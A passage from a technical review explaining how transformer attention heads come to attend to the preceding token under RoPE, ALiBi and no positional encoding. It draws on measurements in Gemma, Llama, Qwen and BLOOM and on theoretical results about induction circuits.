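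|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | **4.00** |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.54 |
| 3 | −0.416 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 3.78 |
| 64 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.998 | 3.79 |
| 6,284 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.98 |

The fast rate of 1 radian provides nearly all the separation between neighbours, accounting for 0.460 of the 0.465 drop in the sum from lag 1 to lag 2. For a small rate $\theta$ the drop is about $\theta^2/2$, so a rate ten times slower produces a drop about a hundred times smaller.

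The fast rate alone would fail at longer lags, as it does with sinusoidal vectors. It gives lag 7 a value of 0.960 and lag 45 a value of 0.9998. At lag 711 it is within two billionths of its peak, since 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns. The slower rates prevent these false matches by lowering the sum. At lag 7, the rate of 0.1 contributes only 0.825. At lag 64, that rate has completed a full turn, and the rate of 0.01 lowers the sum instead. Lag 64 is still the closest competitor over the first 5,000 lags. At lag 6,284, all four rates are back in step and the sum reaches 3.98, so this head would score a token more than 6,000 places back almost as high as the preceding token. The standard RoPE schedule includes rates down to about 0.0001 radians per token, which postpones such a complete return by tens of thousands of tokens.

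Even at lag 1, the sum is only slightly higher than at competing lags, so the softmax gives lag 1 only a small preference. With amplitudes of 1, a query at position 100 gives the preceding token about 5% of its attention. Amplitudes of 5 raise this to about 40%, and amplitudes of 25 to about 99%. Scaling up all amplitudes by the same factor widens every gap without moving the peak.

Real heads have more rates and so need less amplitude in each. A head in Google's open model Gemma-7B has 128 pairs, and with the standard schedule, equal amplitudes of about 1.5 would put 99% of the weight on lag 1. Most of that amplitude would contribute little, because three quarters of the rates are slower than 0.1 and together supply about 1% of the gap between lag 1 and its neighbours. A head can form a narrow peak more efficiently by concentrating its amplitude in the fastest rates.

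Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum sequence length and any tolerance $\epsilon$, a head with RoPE can give the preceding token a weight above $1 - \epsilon$ at every position. Their proof uses a single rotation rate and lets the vectors grow as long as necessary, but the required length can be impractical. With one rate of 1 radian, a query past position 711 needs an amplitude of about 2.5 billion to give lag 1 a weight of 99%, because lag 711 produces almost the same rotation as lag 1. The practical case for RoPE depends on combining many rates, and Barbero and colleagues only remark that their construction extends to that case.

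The same paper proves that a single head without positional encoding cannot do this. If a token occurs twice in a row, its two copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. The result applies to one head acting on token embeddings and does not rule out a solution with several layers.

### Positional heads in Gemma-7B

To find out which rotation rates a trained model uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each coordinate pair in Gemma-7B's queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair can add at most the product of its query and key lengths to the score, so pairs with short vectors hardly matter. In every layer, the slowest rates had by far the longest vectors, which the researchers link to matching content. The fastest rates also had relatively long vectors, mainly in the first and last layers.

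Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer relied on the fastest rotation rates, especially in their keys. One attends to the current token and the other is a previous-token head. The paper reports that heavy use of the fastest rates identified positional heads very consistently. Because these two heads are in the first layer, they cannot use a position signal from earlier heads, as the main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small do.

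A further check compared the attention scores with their upper bound, the product of the query and key vectors' lengths, which a score reaches only if rotation aligns the two vectors perfectly. Across seven consecutive tokens, the previous-token head's score for the preceding token ranged from 13.7 to 35.3, or 18% to 45% of the bound. Its score for the current token ranged from −1.5 to 5.2.

Barbero and colleagues read these figures as support for their construction, in which the key equals the query turned by one step. The support is only partial, because the previous-token head is much further from its bound than the first-layer head that attends to the current token, which reached roughly 70% to 80%. They expected this gap because the previous-token head has to learn an extra rotation for each pair. The bound also assumes that query and key distribute their lengths over the pairs in the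 same proportions, so part of the shortfall may come from unequal amplitudes rather than wrong phases.

The margin matters more than the bound for the attention pattern. The preceding token's score exceeded the current token's by at least 10.6 in all seven cases, which gives odds of at least about 40,000 to 1 after the softmax. This also held when the preceding token was the start token. Moderate vector lengths are enough for such margins. In a last-layer Gemma head that attends to the current token, no pair in a query or key has a length above 10. Two such pairs give an amplitude of at most 6.25 after division by $\sqrt{256}$, and the contributions of several fast pairs add up.

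Some heads that attend to lag 1 also depend on content. Gemma-7B also has a head that attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. An apostrophe at lag 1 scores about 7 and the start token about 2, while other tokens score from about 0 down to −12. The fast rates restrict the search to lag 1, and a slow rate, which turns a quarter of a circle over 8,000 tokens, separates the start token from the rest. The amplitudes and phases in such a head depend on the tokens, so the cosine sum with fixed coefficients does not describe it.

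Barbero and colleagues tested whether models need the fastest rates. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. RoPE reached 4.46, and a model with no positional encoding reached 4.86. Keeping only the fastest quarter of the rates gave 4.53, which recovers most of the difference. Removing the fastest quarter gave 4.46, the same as full RoPE, even though the fastest remaining rate turns only 0.1 radians per token.

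A model evidently has other ways to recover the order of neighbouring tokens, such as longer vectors on the remaining rates or information from the causal mask. On a second dataset, of instruction-following examples, the result was slightly worse than with standard RoPE (6.47 against 6.44). The authors trained these models for 10,000 steps and did not report whether previous-token heads formed in them, so the comparison cannot show how the models recovered token order.

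### Slash patterns in three open models

When a head attends a fixed number of tokens back, its high attention weights form a line parallel to the diagonal of the attention matrix. Cheng and colleagues call this a slash pattern and describe a previous-token head as the special case where the lag is one token. They studied Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all use RoPE.

The paper extends the previous-token score to other lags. It uses 500 long documents from the LongBench V2 benchmark, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and leaves out the first four positions, which attract unusually large attention weights. It counts a head as slash-dominant at a lag from 0 to 4 if the head's average attention weight at that lag is at least 0.1. At lag 1 it lists 39 such heads for Gemma, 50 for Llama and 86 for Qwen. The threshold is lenient, because a head can pass it with 90% of its attention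 elsewhere. Some heads pass at several neighbouring lags, such as Gemma's L0H1, which qualifies at lags 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The three strongest lag-1 heads reported for each model are much more selective. The table gives their average weight at lag 1 on the documents, on random tokens, and on the documents with the rotation switched off for some of the rates.

| Model | Head | Documents | Random tokens | Without some fast rates | Without some medium rates | Without some slow rates |
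|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
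| Qwen | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

Gemma's L0H7 appears to be the first-layer previous-token head from Barbero and colleagues, who count heads from 1.

The random prompts consisted of 6,000 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from the whole vocabulary. The pattern persisted in all nine heads and was stronger in eight. Attention to lag 1 in these heads therefore does not depend on familiar words or grammar. Ordinary text seems to weaken the pattern, presumably because some words attract attention through their content.

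### Nearly constant queries and keys

The cosine sum has fixed coefficients only if queries and keys barely change from token to token. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each direction's share of the matrix's total squared size. If all queries in a text point the same way, the first direction's share is 1.

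On the slash-dominant heads at short lags, the larger of the first direction's shares for queries and keys averaged above 0.9 in every model, while other heads had lower shares. The vector lengths on the slash-dominant heads also varied little, by at most 12% of their mean on average. The residual stream that feeds these heads varies far more. At Llama's L14H26, the stream's first direction holds 27% of the total, and covering 95% takes 400 directions, compared with one for the head's queries.

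Often only the queries or only the keys are nearly constant. L14H26 has a share of 0.965 for its queries but 0.788 for its keys, and Qwen's L21H15 has 0.963 and 0.712. A constant query limits the effect of variation in the keys, because that variation affects the score only in pairs where the query has some length. Still, the keys of these heads contain information about the words, so the formula with fixed amplitudes and phases is an approximation.

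The paper found two ways that a first-layer head gets roughly constant vectors from varied words. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone: they differ from one another but make a similar angle with a common axis, and the head's matrices read mainly that axis. Across the whole vocabulary, the component that Gemma's L0H7 reads for its queries varies by 6.9% of its mean, compared with 953% along a random direction. The cone is looser in Llama, where the component that L0H2 reads varies by 20% for queries and 25% for keys.

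Qwen's attention layers add a learned bias vector to each query and key. In the first layer, this bias is much larger than the part that depends on the token. For the keys of L0H6, the token-dependent part has an average length of 7.1 and the bias has a length of 466.6, so every token has almost the same key. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the output of other heads and MLPs. The paper shows that the query and key vectors in these layers are nearly constant but does not explain how this happens.

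The authors also compressed the query and key matrices of two models, replacing those that needed few directions with low-rank versions. This removed 6.5% of Qwen's query and key parameters. Its average on a set of long-text tasks stayed at 37.8, but its code score fell from 63.7 to 57.1. A similar compression of Llama cut its code score from 49.3 to 36.0. The discarded directions evidently matter for some tasks, though the compression was not limited to slash-dominant heads.

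### Which rates form the peak

To compare rotation rates, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 rates of Llama and Qwen into fast, medium and slow thirds and stopped the rotation for six rates in one third at a time. The affected coordinates still contributed to the score, but their contribution no longer depended on position. The last three columns of the table above show the results at lag 1.

Removing six fast rates cut the average weight of Llama's L14H26 from 0.516 to 0.077 and that of Gemma's L0H7 from 0.904 to 0.043. Removing six medium rates changed little, with the largest drop in Qwen's L0H6, from 0.655 to 0.558. Removing six slow rates changed almost nothing. The paper concludes that fast and medium rates dominate slash patterns, but at lag 1 its figures show that nearly all of the effect comes from the fast rates. The cosine sum predicts this, because Llama's medium third runs from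 about 0.014 down to 0.0002 radians per token, so those cosines barely change between lag 1 and lag 2.

The results for two Gemma heads do not fit this pattern. L19H13 fell to 0.282 and L13H3 to 0.274 regardless of which third of the rates lost its rotation. Differences between the rates cannot explain values that are identical to three decimal places, so the intervention probably altered something else in these heads. Gemma also has 128 rates, and the paper describes how to divide only 64.

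The experiments also found faint lines of attention at lags between 500 and 5,000 in Llama and Qwen. Their average weights are a few thousandths, whereas attention spread evenly over 5,000 tokens would give each token 0.0002. Several of the Qwen heads with these lines also qualify as previous-token heads, including L0H7 (with a line at lag 937) and L6H2 (lag 2,294). The lines look like the false peaks in the worked example, where the fast rotations align again at a long lag.

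If so, slower rates should reduce the weights at long lags, and in some heads they do. Removing six medium rates raised the weight of L6H2 at lag 2,294 from 0.0074 to 0.0138 and that of L4H23 at lag 1,685 from 0.0036 to 0.0103. But in L0H7, the same change halved the weight at lag 937. Each of these small weights takes little attention from the preceding token, though a head can have dozens of such lines.

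### A proof that training finds lag 1, and its assumptions

Barbero and colleagues show by construction that suitable weights exist, and Cheng and colleagues determine whether gradient descent reaches them in a small idealised model. The model's task is regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each followed by its label $y = \langle w, x \rangle$ for a hidden vector $w$ that changes from prompt to prompt, and ends with one more input. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a set of $K$ mutually orthogonal vectors, so the model can answer by finding an earlier copy of the final input and reading off the label after it. This takes a small induction circuit, in which the first layer links each label to the input at lag 1 and the second matches the final input against those linked inputs.

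The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Every embedding contains the same fixed vector, the axis of the cone, in one set of coordinates and the content in another. Training changes only the query matrices, first in layer 1 and then in layer 2, while the key, value and output matrices stay fixed. Layer 1 can read only the shared vector, so its queries and keys are exactly constant by design.

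The proof also assumes two things about the rotation rates. The rates on the content coordinates must be tiny, at most of the order of $1/N^2$ for a prompt of length $N$. The rates on the shared coordinates must add up to a pulse, a function with one high value at zero and the same lower value everywhere else:

$$\Big|\sum_{s} \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\,\delta_0(x) - C_2\Big| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{for all whole numbers } |x| \le N$$

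Here $\delta_0(x)$ is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 elsewhere, $C_1$ is the height of the pulse, and $C_2$ is its floor. The error $\epsilon$ may be at most a constant times $C_1/N$.

Under these assumptions, and for prompts that are long compared with the number of distinct inputs and the size of the embeddings, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ brings the first layer's weight at lag 1 above $1 - \epsilon_1$ at every position. The tolerance $\epsilon_1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the number of training steps is at most of the order of

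$$\frac{K N \log N}{\eta\, C_1} + \frac{K \log\big(1/(K\epsilon_1)\big)}{\epsilon_1\, \eta\, C_1}$$

A taller pulse shortens training. Once the first head has formed, the second layer learns to attend to the labels whose inputs match the final input, and the loss approaches zero. The trained model also handles hidden vectors $w$ that were absent from training. The first head attends to lag 1 because each label in the data comes directly after its input. If each label came five places after its input, then by the same argument the head would attend to lag 5.

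Of the theorem's conditions, the pulse condition matches real models least well. Cheng and colleagues plotted the cosine sum over the most active rates in their three models and judged its shape consistent with the condition, but the sum does not strictly meet it. The standard schedule has no rate above 1 radian per token, and for any rate up to 1 the cosine falls at least three times as far two steps from the peak as it does one step from it, whereas a pulse falls equally far at both. With equal amplitudes, the error $\epsilon$ is therefore at least about a third of $C_1$, whatever the rates and prompt length, while the theorem requires an error that shrinks as prompts grow. In the worked example, the sum is 3.54 at lag 2, falls to 2.56 at lag 3 and is back up to 3.78 at lag 7.

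The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still succeed when it does not hold. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all have previous-token heads, but the theorem does not yet explain how gradient descent produces them with RoPE's actual rates, when all matrices train at once and the shared vector has to emerge from the embeddings. Neither paper shows how much these models' induction circuits depend on the heads it describes. Both measured where heads attend, but neither removed the previous-token heads to see whether the model stopped continuing repeated patterns. Some of the strongest previous-token heads seem badly placed to support induction. Qwen's L21H15 is in the 22nd of 28 layers, so it could serve only the induction heads in the six layers above it.

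## Previous-token heads with ALiBi

ALiBi adds a bias toward recent tokens directly to the attention score, so a head does not have to build its positional signal from embeddings or rotations. But the bias is strongest for the current token and falls off too slowly to separate the previous token cleanly from the one before it, so a previous-token head in an ALiBi model also has to correct for the bias.

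### What the penalty alone produces

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi and its standard slopes. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With $n$ heads, the first slope is $2^{-8/n}$, and each later slope is the previous one multiplied by $2^{-8/n}$.

To isolate the positional part of such a head, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) applies the softmax to the bias terms alone. For slope $\mu$ and a query at position $i$, this gives

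$$a(\text{lag}) = \frac{(1 - e^{-\mu})\, e^{-\mu \cdot \text{lag}}}{1 - e^{-\mu i}}$$

Far into a text, the denominator is close to 1, and the weights shrink by a factor of $e^{-\mu}$ with every step back. At slope 1/2, lag 0 receives 39% of the attention, lag 1 receives 24%, lag 2 receives 14% and lag 3 receives 9%. At slope 1/256, each of these lags receives about 0.4%.

ALiBi's bias alone never gives the previous token the most attention, whatever the slope $\mu$. In a long text, the previous token's share is $e^{-\mu}(1 - e^{-\mu})$, which peaks at 25% when $\mu$ is about 0.69. Steeper slopes move attention to the current token, and flatter ones spread it over earlier tokens.

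### The ceiling on lag 1

A head can do better if its queries and keys give the current token a very low score. Suppose that a first-layer head suppresses the current token completely and that all earlier tokens have equal content scores. The remaining weights still shrink by $e^{-\mu}$ per step, but the series now starts at lag 1, so lag 1 takes over the share that the current token had:

$$a(1) = \frac{e^{-\mu}}{e^{-\mu} + e^{-2\mu} + e^{-3\mu} + \dots} = 1 - e^{-\mu}$$

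At slope 1/2 this is 39%. The share is higher early in a text because there are fewer earlier tokens to attend to. It is 46% at position 5 and 100% at position 2, where there is only one earlier token.

Models with more heads have a steeper first slope and so a higher ceiling. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, gives the same slope rule as Press and colleagues.

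| Heads per layer | Example | Steepest slope | Ceiling at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | models of Press and colleagues | 0.50 | 39% |
| 16 | BLOOM-560m | 0.71 | 51% |
| 32 | MPT-7B | 0.84 | 57% |
| 64 | Falcon-RW-7B | 0.92 | 60% |
| 112 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.95 | 61% |

The rule keeps every slope below 1, so the ceiling stays below $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, however many heads a layer has.

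Head L2H2 in GPT-2 small attends to the previous token in much the same way, but GPT-2 has to learn the rise in attention score toward more recent tokens that ALiBi builds in. Training can make GPT-2's score rise as steeply as the head needs, whereas ALiBi's slope is fixed.

### Why suppression also hits repeated tokens

As in GPT-2 small, suppression by matching also lowers the score of earlier copies of the current token. A first-layer head in an ALiBi model has no alternative to matching, because its queries and keys contain no positional information. When a word occurs twice in a row, as in "had had", a head with a slope of 1/2 and a suppression of 5 gives 0.4% of its attention to the preceding token and 39% to the token before that, so it copies the wrong word.

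Giving up the suppression helps only partly. When a token is doubled, the copy at lag 0 always scores $\mu$ higher than the copy at lag 1, so lag 1 can never receive more than $1/(1 + e^{\mu})$ of the attention, which is 38% at slope 1/2. Barbero and colleagues' bound for a head without positional encoding is one half, so ALiBi's recency bias lowers the bound on doubled tokens.

When one token repeats many times in a row, ALiBi's bias doesn't affect what a head copies from the run. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Under Repetition* that ALiBi changes the attention weights but leaves the value vectors identical, so shifting weight among the copies doesn't change the output. RoPE has the same limitation when it rotates only queries and keys. The weight on other tokens, such as a start marker, can still change with the length of the run. The paper proves that in one implementation,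 which computes the penalty by repeatedly adding the slope, rounding eventually removes this signal too, so past a certain run length another copy doesn't change the model's prediction.

### Ways past the ceiling

The simplest fix is a steeper slope. Putting 99% of the weight on lag 1 takes a slope of about 4.6, nine times the steepest slope in an eight-head model. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes, but models with them handled longer texts poorly. After trying around ten sets by hand, they found that slopes between 0 and 1, packed more densely towards 0, worked best. They chose the slopes for performance on long inputs, so their results are weak evidence about which slopes suit a previous-token head.

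A hard window removes the ceiling. *Repeat After Me* (2024) introduced Hard-ALiBi for a theoretical construction that copies text by matching short token sequences. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) defines the bias as zero inside a fixed-length window and minus infinity outside it, and leaves some heads without a window. A head with a two-token window can attend only to lags 0 and 1. If it suppresses the current token, nearly all its attention goes to lag 1. Doubled tokens do no harm, because the head copies the right token identity whichever of the two it attends to.

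Content differences can sometimes lift lag 1 above the ceiling. If a text alternates between words and separators and the head ignores separators, a query at a separator attends only to lags 1, 3, 5 and so on. The share of lag 1 is then $1 - e^{-2\mu}$, or 63% at slope 1/2. Content differences help less in ordinary text, because a token with a high content score attracts attention from several later positions, not just the next one.

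A second layer offers a more general solution. A first-layer head at the ceiling with slope 1/2 outputs a mixture of earlier tokens, with 39% from lag 1, 24% from lag 2 and 14% from lag 3. A second-layer head can use this mixture as its query and compare it with the identity of each token. If it multiplies the match by 30, the preceding token scores 4.6 points higher than the token at lag 2, and the second head's own penalty adds 0.5 to the gap if it has the same slope. Lag 1 then receives about 99% of the attention.

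This construction fails when one token fills lags 2, 3 and 4, because its shares add up to 47%, more than the preceding token's 39%. Doubled tokens also remain a problem unless the first-layer head leaves the current token unsuppressed and the second-layer head subtracts that token's known share, which removes one copy and leaves the other.

An induction head can apply the same amplification when it reads the imprecise copies as keys, so the ceiling on how clean a first-layer attention pattern can be doesn't stop an ALiBi model from building an induction circuit.

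### A theory of induction heads built on linear biases

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove how well two-layer transformers can represent induction heads, using a modified ALiBi bias. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, it is

$$\phi(i - j) = \begin{cases} -p\,(i - j - 1) & \text{if } i - j \ge 1 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This differs from ALiBi in two ways that favour a previous-token head. The mask removes the current token, so the head does not need to suppress attention to it, and doubled tokens cause no trouble. The slope $p$ is trainable and has no upper limit. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) also assumes this mask, in a construction without positional encoding.

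The target is an idealised induction head, which averages earlier tokens $x_s$ with weights that depend on how well each one's predecessor matches the current token $x_L$:

$$\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} x_s \; \text{softmax}\big(x_L^{\top} W^{\star} x_{s-1}\big)$$

A transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can approximate this function with an error of at most $C/e^{p}$ at any sequence length. The proof sets the first layer's query and key matrices to zero, so the bias alone directs the head to the preceding token. It sets the second layer's slope to zero, so positional encoding plays no part in matching.

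The factor $e^{-p}$ is the share of attention that goes to lags other than 1, which equals one minus the ceiling above. In the proof, $C$ is twice the sum of the absolute entries of $W^{\star}$, so a head that matches more sharply needs a larger $p$. A slope of 4.6 makes the factor 0.01, but with the standard slopes it never falls below 0.37. The theorem therefore guarantees little for released ALiBi models, even before accounting for their different mask.

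Wang and colleagues extend the result to heads that match several preceding tokens. The first layer must then extract the tokens one back, two back and so on separately. A single decaying attention pattern cannot isolate the token two back, but a weighted sum of several heads with different slopes can do so if some of the weights are negative. The error falls as any chosen power of $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of heads, once $H$ is large relative to the number of tokens to match. In a test with three-token matches, a model with eight heads and eight dimensions learned the task, while one with two heads and two dimensions failed. Both quantities changed together, so the test does not separate their effects.

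The paper uses a linear bias for simplicity. According to the paper, the results should carry over to other additive biases, such as the ones Google's T5 model learns for each distance. The paper leaves the harder case of RoPE open.

The paper's training analysis first makes the first layer's slope the only trainable parameter. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, that slope grows without limit, and the layer becomes an exact previous-token head. In an ordinary two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, the slopes did change before the query and key matrices, but the plotted norm of all the slopes together reached only about 0.5. A bias with a slope of that size puts at most about 40% of the attention on lag 1, so the unlimited growth seems to be specific to the simplified setting.

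### When distant attention weights become exactly zero

*When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, August 2026) described a numerical failure in ALiBi. The softmax computes $e^x$ for each score $x$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, $e^x$ rounds to exactly zero once $x$ falls below about −92. In 32-bit precision the threshold is about −103. Because ALiBi's penalty grows with distance, every head reaches the threshold at some lag. Tokens beyond that lag get zero attention, and the softmax divides the attention among the remaining tokens.

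The paper calculates the lag at which this happens when the content score is zero. In BLOOM-560m it is 124 tokens for the steepest head and 22,358 for the flattest. In Falcon-RW-7B, an English-language model, it is 95 tokens for the steepest head. These figures correspond to an exponent of −87.3, where numbers start to lose precision. Complete underflow in bfloat16 would take 131 tokens for BLOOM-560m's steepest head and 23,601 for its flattest. For MPT-7B, which clips its bias, the paper lists much shorter distances, from 10 to 2,000 tokens. When the researchers ran all three models on web documents, the measured share of zero weights closely followed the calculated curve.

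Attention to lag 1 is almost immune to this failure, which affects heads that have to find a match far back. The lag-1 penalty is below 1 in every model that follows the standard slope rule, so a zero weight would require some other token to lead by more than 90 points. The redistribution is also negligible for a previous-token head. In the steepest BLOOM-560m head, with equal content scores and the current token suppressed, all tokens at lag 124 or beyond together receive about $10^{-38}$ of the attention.

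The proposed remedies can affect lag 1 much more than the failure does. Schröder and colleagues trained decoder models with 148 million parameters under several versions of ALiBi, with three random seeds each. One version used slopes flat enough to avoid zero weights within the 2,048-token training context. Its steepest slope is roughly 0.04, which puts the ceiling at lag 1 near 4%. Validation loss rose from 2.846 to 2.876. The models were also given two retrieval tests, which both end with a phrase that appeared earlier just before the answer. On passkey retrieval, where the rest of the text is repetitive filler, the score within the training context rose from 0.93 to 0.98. But on a test that hides the answer in a real document, it fell from 0.68 to 0.48. An induction circuit could in principle solve both tests, so the results do not settle whether the loss of steep heads weakened that circuit.

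Another remedy replaces the lag in the penalty with $\log(\text{lag} + 1)$. The attention from the bias alone then falls as a power of the distance, so slowly that distant tokens together receive substantial attention. At position 2,048, a head with slope 0.71 that suppresses the current token gives lag 1 about 2% of its attention, compared with 51% under the linear penalty. This version greatly improved passkey retrieval beyond the training length, but its validation loss was 2.883, and within the training context its score on the hidden-answer test fell to 0.41. Clamping the bias at −87 avoids the zeros without changing anything at lag 1.

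### What researchers have measured in ALiBi models

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct study of previous-token heads in a released ALiBi model. The paper ranked the heads of seven models by how strongly they attend to the preceding token and examined $M$, the product of the query and key matrices, in the top five heads of each model. It measured how much of $M$'s eigenvalues is imaginary, which indicates how far $M$ acts like a rotation. In the three RoPE models, the median previous-token head was more rotational than 79% to 89% of the heads in the same model. The figure was 26% in BLOOM-1b1, the ALiBi model, and 14% to 23% in the three models with learned absolute encodings.

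Li attributes the BLOOM result to the bias, which supplies position without $M$. This only partly fits the arithmetic above, because a first-layer head still has to suppress the current token. Suppression by matching tends to make $M$ symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has no imaginary eigenvalues. The measurement is therefore consistent with suppression by matching but does not test for it. BLOOM-1b1 is also the only ALiBi model in the comparison. Ranking finds a model's strongest previous-token heads even if all of them are weak, so it does not show how close BLOOM's heads come to the ceiling.

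Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, classified every head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters by its attention to the first token of the text. Between 31% and 44% of heads gave most of their attention to that token. In the 16-head models, these heads cluster in the last seven of each layer, with slopes from 0.03 down to 0.004. Schallon calls these slopes the steepest, but by the paper's own formula they are the flattest. The steep heads, which could best attend to the previous token, therefore mostly don't show this pattern, but that does not make them previous-token heads.

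No published study appears to report attention at lag 1 head by head for MPT or Falcon-RW, but the repeated-sequence test would provide these figures. On random tokens, first-layer heads in BLOOM-560m should average no more than about half of their attention at lag 1, while heads in later layers could exceed that by combining the outputs of earlier heads.

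## How the causal mask reveals position without an encoding

A transformer with no positional encoding (NoPE) can recover position only from the causal mask, which lets the first token attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Each token therefore averages over a different number of tokens, and that number equals its position. Without the mask, every token would average over the same set.

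### Why order takes two layers

Without positional encoding, a single masked attention layer can recover how many tokens precede a position, but not their order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) illustrates this with the sequences "a b c" and "b a c". At the third position, the query comes from c in both sequences, and the keys and values come from the same three tokens, so the output is identical whatever the weights. More generally, rearranging the earlier tokens in a one-layer model cannot change the output at the last position.

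A second layer attends to the first layer's outputs, which differ between the two sequences. At position 1, the first layer's output depends only on a in "a b c" and only on b in "b a c". Suppose that a has the value 1, that b and c have the value 0, and that both layers spread their attention evenly. For "a b c", the first layer produces 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at the three positions. For "b a c", it produces 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The second layer averages these numbers at position 3 and gets 0.61 for the first sequence and 0.28 for the second. The two-layer model is therefore sensitive to order, even though each layer treats its input as a set.

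Irie traces the result to a 2019 paper that trained NoPE language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers. These models did better on a corpus of books than versions with sinusoidal encodings. The finding attracted little notice until other researchers rediscovered it three years later.

### What a model loses without an encoding

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) rediscovered this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained language models from scratch with no positional encoding, learned absolute encodings, sinusoidal encodings or ALiBi, and compared their perplexity on held-out text. One set of models used WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, and the others used 21 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixture of English text.

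| Dataset | Parameters | Sequence length | NoPE | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 247 million | 512 | 20.97 | 20.42 | 20.16 | 19.71 |
| The Pile | 125 million | 1,024 | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| The Pile | 350 million | 1,024 | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| The Pile | 760 million | 1,024 | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| The Pile | 1.3 billion | 1,024 | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |
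| The Pile | 1.3 billion | 256 | 14.98 | 14.94 | 14.84 | 14.65 |
| The Pile | 1.3 billion | 512 | 13.82 | 13.77 | 13.66 | 13.37 |
| The Pile | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 12.87 | 12.72 | 12.62 | 12.06 |

On the Pile, NoPE models come within 1.2% of models with learned encodings in every comparison. The gap to ALiBi is larger, but it narrows from 11% at 125 million parameters to 5% at 1.3 billion. It grows with sequence length, from 2% at 256 tokens to 7% at 2,048. Haviv and colleagues describe the gaps between NoPE, learned and sinusoidal encodings as almost constant across lengths. This holds up to 1,024 tokens, but at 2,048 the gap between NoPE and learned encodings roughly triples.

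The WikiText-103 gap of 0.55 to the learned encoding is hard to interpret, because five runs of a similar model on this dataset, with longer inputs, differed by up to 0.9 in an earlier study. Still, NoPE has the worst perplexity in all eight rows, so the small deficit is probably real. NoPE did about as well as the learned encoding or slightly worse in each of eight segments of the sequence, so the deficit is not confined to one part of the text. A concurrent study found a similarly small deficit on 27 downstream tasks, with an average accuracy of 41.2% for NoPE, 41.7% for learned encodings and 43.7% for ALiBi.

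Masked language models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so they use no causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained one with the architecture of RoBERTa large on 128-token sequences. Its perplexity was 147.18 without positional encoding, compared with 4.06 with learned encodings, 4.07 with sinusoids and 4.00 with ALiBi. Removing positional encoding worsens a causal model by only a few percent. This difference is strong evidence that the causal mask supplies positional information, although the two kinds of model also have different training objectives.

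### Reading positions out of a NoPE model

Haviv and colleagues used probes to test whether the NoPE model represents position internally. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. Each probe was a two-layer network that took a token's vector after a given transformer layer and predicted which of 1,024 positions the token held. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

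At the input to the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, it could predict token positions more accurately than in the ALiBi model. ALiBi's penalty gives lag directly, which leaves less need for absolute positions. By the middle layers, the probe was about as accurate on the NoPE model as on the model with learned encodings. All the models lost much of this positional information in the last few layers. The probe was more accurate near the start of a sequence than later.

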